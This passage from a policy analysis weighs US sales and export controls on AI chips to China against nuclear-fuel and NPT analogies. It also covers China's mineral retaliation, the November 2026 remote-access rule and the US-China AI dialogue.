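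The list of buyers is also hard to reconcile with a policy aimed mainly at China's military. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and together account for 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the risks. Commerce replied that its January rule had added significant national security requirements.

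### The case for selling to China

People who favor selling chips to China make three main arguments.

The first gain is that Chinese developers who use American chips will keep using American software. If they switch to Huawei's chips, they have to change programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software, and engineers who know CUDA have to learn another system. Lutnick argued on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. Nvidia made a similar argument about the whole world, telling the AP that "America's AI tech stack can be the world's standard if we race". The company warned against repeating what happened with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier.

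The second argument is that sales pay for American research. Nvidia said in 2025 that tight controls would cost it an extra $5.5 billion, some of which it might have spent designing its next chip.

The third is that each chip Nvidia sells in China replaces one that Huawei would have sold. ITIF thinks the controls created a protected market, and renewed sales would open it to competition. With fewer customers, Huawei would have less money to improve its chips and fewer outside engineers writing software for them.

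The last argument depends heavily on whether Huawei can meet demand. It can't at present, because SMIC has almost no spare capacity. If Tencent buys Nvidia chips, Huawei can sell its own to the next company in line, so it loses little revenue and China ends up with both sets of chips. The argument would be stronger once the shortage ends, which UBS expects around 2030. Nvidia's sales might then take revenue from Huawei without adding as much to China's total computing power.

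In July 2025, Moolenaar suggested a compromise in which the United States would allow sales of chips just ahead of what China can make in large numbers, and raise this performance limit as Chinese chips improve. American companies could then compete with Huawei without offering China a much better chip. But the proposal sets no limit on quantity. According to his letter, SMIC would make only 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. If China could buy millions of foreign chips, even ones no better than Huawei's, it could train models that its own chip production could not support.

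Moolenaar himself made a related point in a December letter objecting to H200 sales, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He wrote that "aggregate computing power", rather than the efficiency of each chip, would drive progress in AI. He also disputed the claim that Huawei was catching up, which had reportedly influenced Trump's decision. He said Huawei's gains came from parts it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse because it had to rely on Chinese factories.

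### What a sale does to the lead

If sales raise a rival's computing power by a share s, the time-lag formula implies that they shorten its lag by:

ln(1 + s) / ln G

G is again the yearly growth in effective compute. When G is 15, sales that add 10 percent to China's computing power shorten the lag by about two weeks, and sales that add 50 percent shorten it by nearly two months. One shipment therefore makes little difference, but a policy that allows large shipments every year could shorten the lag substantially.

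The revenue from a sale would be unlikely to make up for this. Suppose the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and sells it one chip. To keep the ratio at ten to one, American laboratories need ten more chips of the same quality, and the price of one chip can't pay for ten. Nvidia could instead spend the money on research that improves every chip it makes later, so this comparison somewhat understates the value of the revenue. But that research takes years to produce a new chip, while the Chinese buyer can use the chip it bought immediately. The revenue argument is therefore weakest for someone who expects the decisive event in AI within a few years.

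The argument about software has better evidence. Most large Chinese companies still train their models with CUDA, and adapting a large training program to another chip takes time and skilled engineers. Running a finished model on different chips is easier. DeepSeek already uses Huawei chips to serve some of its users, and a company can use Huawei and Nvidia chips at once, choosing whichever it can get. Chinese companies can therefore buy more from Huawei without giving up Nvidia altogether.

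Once a company has adapted its software to Huawei's chips, it can switch again much more easily, so the United States may be able to use software dependence as leverage only once. By stopping H20 sales in 2025 and then allowing them again, it gave Chinese companies a reason to adapt their software, just as earlier interruptions in American fuel supplies gave utilities a reason to look for another seller.

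Chinese developers who stay with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, can still use it to train models that compete with American ones. Their preference for CUDA brings Nvidia revenue and may give American companies more say over technical standards, but it doesn't slow Chinese AI unless the United States is prepared to stop selling to China.

### How chips differ from nuclear fuel

The argument for making China dependent on American chips resembles the argument for selling reactor fuel. In both cases, the supplier hopes the buyer won't build its own industry and will fear losing access. But owning a chip is quite different from having a supply of fuel, while renting computing power is more similar to it.

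| | Reactor fuel | Chips the buyer owns | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long one purchase lasts | A few years, until the reactor has used it | Years of continuous use | As long as the provider allows |
| Effect of a cutoff | The reactor stops when its fuel runs out | Existing chips keep working, but the buyer can't add more | Work on the rented chips stops immediately |
| What the buyer keeps | Used fuel, normally under safeguards | The chips, and any models trained on them | Any models it has already trained and copied |
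| Connection to the capability that worries the supplier | Makes an enrichment plant less necessary | Provides the computing power directly | Provides the computing power for a time |

Suppose a laboratory owns 50,000 American chips and plans to buy another 25,000 over the next year. If the United States stops selling, the laboratory will end the year with 50,000 chips instead of 75,000. That could set it back by nearly two months when G is 15, but it can continue working. A laboratory that rents all 50,000 could lose them all in a day. The reactor operator in the earlier example is between the two, with full power for 12 months and then none for 18.

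Chips fail or become too inefficient to be worth running, so a laboratory that could never replace them would eventually lose its computing power. Its chips would also become less useful as other laboratories bought better ones. But a cutoff would take years to do its full damage, which makes it a weak threat in a dispute that lasts a few months.

The more important difference is that reactor fuel substitutes for the enrichment plant the supplier fears, while AI chips give the buyer the computing power to train advanced models, which is the capability the supplier wants to limit.

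The fuel comparison works better if the dangerous capability is making chips rather than using them. Selling chips to China could make Chinese chip factories less profitable, just as selling fuel makes enrichment plants less profitable. But the American government would have to help Chinese AI now in the hope of weakening China's chip industry later. It might accept that tradeoff if it expected the decisive event around 2050. Fuel sales don't involve the same tradeoff, because a country that buys low-enriched fuel doesn't move much closer to a bomb in the meantime.

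Renting out computing power avoids some of these problems. The provider keeps the chips, can see who is paying for them and can end the service, although the November 2026 rule limits how much computing power data centers outside the United States can rent to Chinese companies without a license. But while the rental lasts, rented chips add as much to a laboratory's computing power as chips it owns. The customer can also keep using a model it trained on rented chips after the provider closes its account, whereas a reactor stops producing electricity once it has no fuel.

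Renting therefore seems to suit a country that the United States wants to influence better than one it wants to keep behind. Chips in American-operated data centers in Qatar can give the United States leverage without helping a rival, as long as the operators know their customers. Renting to China would shrink the American lead, even if it also added leverage.

### What would show that the leverage exists

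The United States has leverage over a buyer of American chips only if the buyer would lose something important if supply stopped, and that loss would change what the buyer does. The buyer's preference for American chips isn't enough to show this leverage.

Moonshot's warning about longer gaps between its releases is some evidence that losing rented computing power does serious damage. Better evidence of this harm would be a measured delay, such as any extra time DeepSeek needs to train V5 mainly on Huawei's chips, compared with its previous models. If V5 arrived on time and performed well, other Chinese laboratories would have less reason to fear a cutoff.

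Concessions are harder to find. The United States resumed H20 sales as part of the 2025 agreement on rare-earth magnets, but American manufacturers needed those magnets, so the deal could equally show Chinese leverage over the United States. Beijing later blocked purchases of the H20, so it probably had not given up much to get the chip. In a clearer case, Washington would make a specific demand, threaten to stop supplies, and get a concession that China had previously refused.

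Buyers can also reduce the leverage before anyone uses it, as Tencent may do by moving part of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. That would show that Tencent takes the threat seriously, but also that the threat is weakening.

The Gulf may be a better test, because countries there can't yet make their own advanced chips and have less to threaten the United States with. G42 gave up Chinese hardware when it still hoped to receive American chips. If Washington asks QAI to turn away a profitable Chinese customer in 2029, after all 100,000 of its chips have arrived, Qatar's answer will show how much leverage Washington still has.

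## What the target is offered and how it responds

Qatar can get advanced American chips by accepting security conditions, and a member of the NPT can get a reactor by accepting safeguards. China has no similar way to qualify for the best American chips. It has responded by restricting minerals that American companies need, and the two governments now bargain over both sets of controls.

### What the NPT offers states without the bomb

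Diplomats often describe the NPT as a bargain. Members without nuclear weapons renounce them in Article II, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty calls the peaceful use of nuclear energy an "inalienable right" and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The right applies only to members that keep their promise not to seek weapons. The article doesn't mention enrichment. Iran insists that the right includes it, while suppliers can reply that the article doesn't oblige them to sell anyone a particular plant. Even so, a country that can't buy an enrichment plant gets less than the article seems to offer.

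In Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member agrees to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline for disarmament and provides for no inspections. It is therefore much easier to check whether a state without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil, is keeping its side of the bargain than whether the United States is.

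Still, a government that wants nuclear power knows what it has to do, and inspectors can confirm that it has done so. Because nearly every country has agreed to the rules, suppliers can also ask other governments to help enforce them.

### The complaint about disarmament

Many members without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear states have not kept their promise. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*. That is far below the roughly 70,000 of the mid-1980s, but some states are now expanding their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons, expired in February 2026.

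The members met in New York that spring to review the treaty and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a sentence about Iran was a major cause. The United States insisted on stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this wording and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

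The five recognized nuclear states disagreed about much at the conference, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft no longer described disarmament as urgent. Negotiators had also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Members without nuclear weapons have had less bargaining power since the 1995 extension, because they can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

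Speaking for a group that includes Brazil and South Africa, Ireland complained afterward that the nuclear states had shown too little flexibility. South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons, and Brazil had given up trying to get them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear states that if they did not keep their own promises, they should not assume others would keep theirs.

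The failure doesn't change anyone's legal obligations, and North Korea is the only member ever to announce its withdrawal. Most members probably benefit from their neighbors' promises not to build a bomb, even if they think the nuclear states have treated them unfairly. But the dispute could make them less willing to accept stricter inspections or export rules.

### Why China can't earn the best chips

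A Chinese laboratory that kept its models' weights secret, refused military work and let American inspectors into its data centers would still need a license for advanced chips, because the requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters. The January 2026 policy lets a Chinese buyer qualify, for instance by screening its own customers, but only for chips at about the level of the H200.

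According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November 2026 that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such a sale would depend on Nvidia's progress rather than on anything China does.

A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can't easily offer it more in return for good behavior, because supplying its best chips would shrink the lead. The controls therefore depend on the power of the United States and a few allies to refuse to supply chips, and China has no reason to help enforce them.

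The United States could give China a condition to meet by trading the controls for something else, as it has already done with some of them in exchange for Chinese minerals. But such a trade would only pause the controls. Getting rare-earth magnets from China doesn't make Chinese AI any less capable, so an American official who wanted to stay ahead would have the same reason to restrict chips after the trade as before.

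China could meet a condition that limits AI itself, such as a verified promise not to release models that help terrorists. If American officials mainly fear that a Chinese laboratory will release such a model, the promise would remove part of the reason for the controls. It would not satisfy officials who want the largest possible lead, because China could keep the promise and still catch up.

### How China has retaliated

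China has built up its own export controls. It first restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in August 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S.* In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls, according to Caras y Caretas' *China prorroga hasta el 27 de enero la pausa al veto* (2026). VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) gives most of the later dates.

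| Date | American action | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Chip controls already in force | Restricts gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Tightens controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Bans sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announces tariffs on most countries | Restricts seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Broadens its rare-earth controls |
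| October–November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule for a year and cuts tariffs | Suspends the December 2024 ban and the October 2025 controls for about a year |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Threatens countermeasures, but extends the suspension of the ban to January 27, 2027 |

These controls give China leverage because it dominates the supply. It accounts for 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 percent of the natural graphite, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Few targets of nuclear controls could hurt their suppliers this much. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, depended on the United States for their defense.

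China's ban is a better bargaining tool than the chip controls, because the United States can get it suspended by holding back its own restrictions. Other Chinese controls are less negotiable. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that exporters still need licenses and China still forbids sales to American military users.

Beijing has also investigated American chip companies. In May 2023, after a security review, it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the memory maker Micron. It opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia in December 2024, a week after new American controls, and one of Qualcomm in October 2025. The timing suggests retaliation, though the authorities may have had legal grounds. The White House said after the 2025 truce that China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

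Chinese leaders say the United States is trying to hold their country back. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reported that, after the November 2026 rule, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said Washington "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries". American officials have denied wanting to damage China's economy. But no Chinese concession would clearly end the controls, so Beijing has good reason to plan as if they were permanent.

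### The rule of November 16 and the Shenzhen summit

BIS issued its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. The rule put at risk a tacit understanding, described in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting its minerals. American officials were already complaining that Chinese magnets were arriving too slowly.

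The rule may have had more to do with politics in Washington than with bargaining, although its timing makes it look like a bargaining move. The Treasury and the National Security Council had pushed it through while the Commerce Department was under attack over Megaspeed. CNA also cites reports that Trump had postponed tougher limits. Asked about the divisions in his administration, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

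The two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. They agreed to draw up a plan for a stable relationship and promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. They announced no agreement on chips.

China had threatened countermeasures two days before the meeting, but on November 24 it instead extended the suspension of its minerals ban, though only by two months. The wider trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, so Beijing can wait to see what Washington does before deciding whether to retaliate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China has an incentive to protect its relationship with Trump because others in his administration want stricter controls.

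After the 2025 truce, Joe Mazur of the consultancy Trivium China described Beijing's strategy as "never striking first but always striking back", according to Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*. His description fit the events of 2025 well, but by late November 2026 China had not yet retaliated against the new rule.

### The AI dialogue

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November. UDN reported that they had set the next round for November 27.

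Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks. UDN reports that they were preparing the AI round as part of the trade talks. That would make it easier to exchange chips for limits on AI, if the two governments wanted to.

The agenda has been modest so far. Bessent said he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the newspaper that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but that a "grand bargain" on AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

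After Shenzhen, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Bessent also said American laboratories must keep their advantage. Nothing indicates that the United States offered chips in exchange for the agreement. Each government may want the other to keep humans in control, in which case neither had to offer anything else to get the other's promise.

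### Whether the United States should trade its controls

Opponents of bargaining can point to 2025, when China restricted rare earths and the United States shelved its subsidiary rule. If retaliation gets results, China has a reason to retaliate again. Allies may also doubt that a control protects their security if Washington will drop it for a trade deal. Chatham House argues that the shifts in American chip policy have already made it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. The controls depend on their cooperation because their companies supply essential parts of the chip industry.

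A promise not to add new controls can also weaken existing ones. Chinese companies got around the earlier rules mainly by renting chips abroad, though the Institute for Progress also expected smuggled chips to provide 7 percent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. If the United States had kept to the tacit understanding, it could not have closed the rental loophole.

The argument for bargaining is that the lead is temporary, so the United States should trade some of it while China still wants what it can offer. If UBS is right that China's chip shortage will end by about 2030, permission to import chips could be valuable to China in 2028 but worth little two years later.

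But the shortage that makes the chips valuable to China also makes denying them effective. Suppose the United States let China import enough chips to raise its computing power by a third. The time-lag formula implies that this would shorten China's lag by a little over a month if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Trading that month for soybean purchases would be hard to defend on security grounds, but trading it for a verified ban on releasing the most dangerous models might be worthwhile, especially for an official who wants the lead mainly to keep such models from spreading.

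Under the 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. A similar deal with China on AI would be harder to verify. It would also be hard to reverse if the United States supplied chips rather than rented computing power, since China could keep the chips after breaking its promise.

It's also unclear which concessions China would offer something in return for. Beijing has discouraged purchases of the H200, so permission to buy more of them may be worth little. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the Match Act, the bill to restrict sales of chipmaking tools, is probably "a pretty big red line" for China. Beijing might offer more to keep access to those tools than to buy second-best chips. But an American government that expects a long contest would be least willing to trade away controls on tools.

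Congress may soon limit what Trump can offer China. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that they were signaling a push for strict controls on advanced AI chips. If Congress writes a ban on Blackwell sales into law, a president can't lift it in exchange for minerals. That would make the controls more credible as a security policy, but it would also be harder to offer China chips in return for limits on AI.
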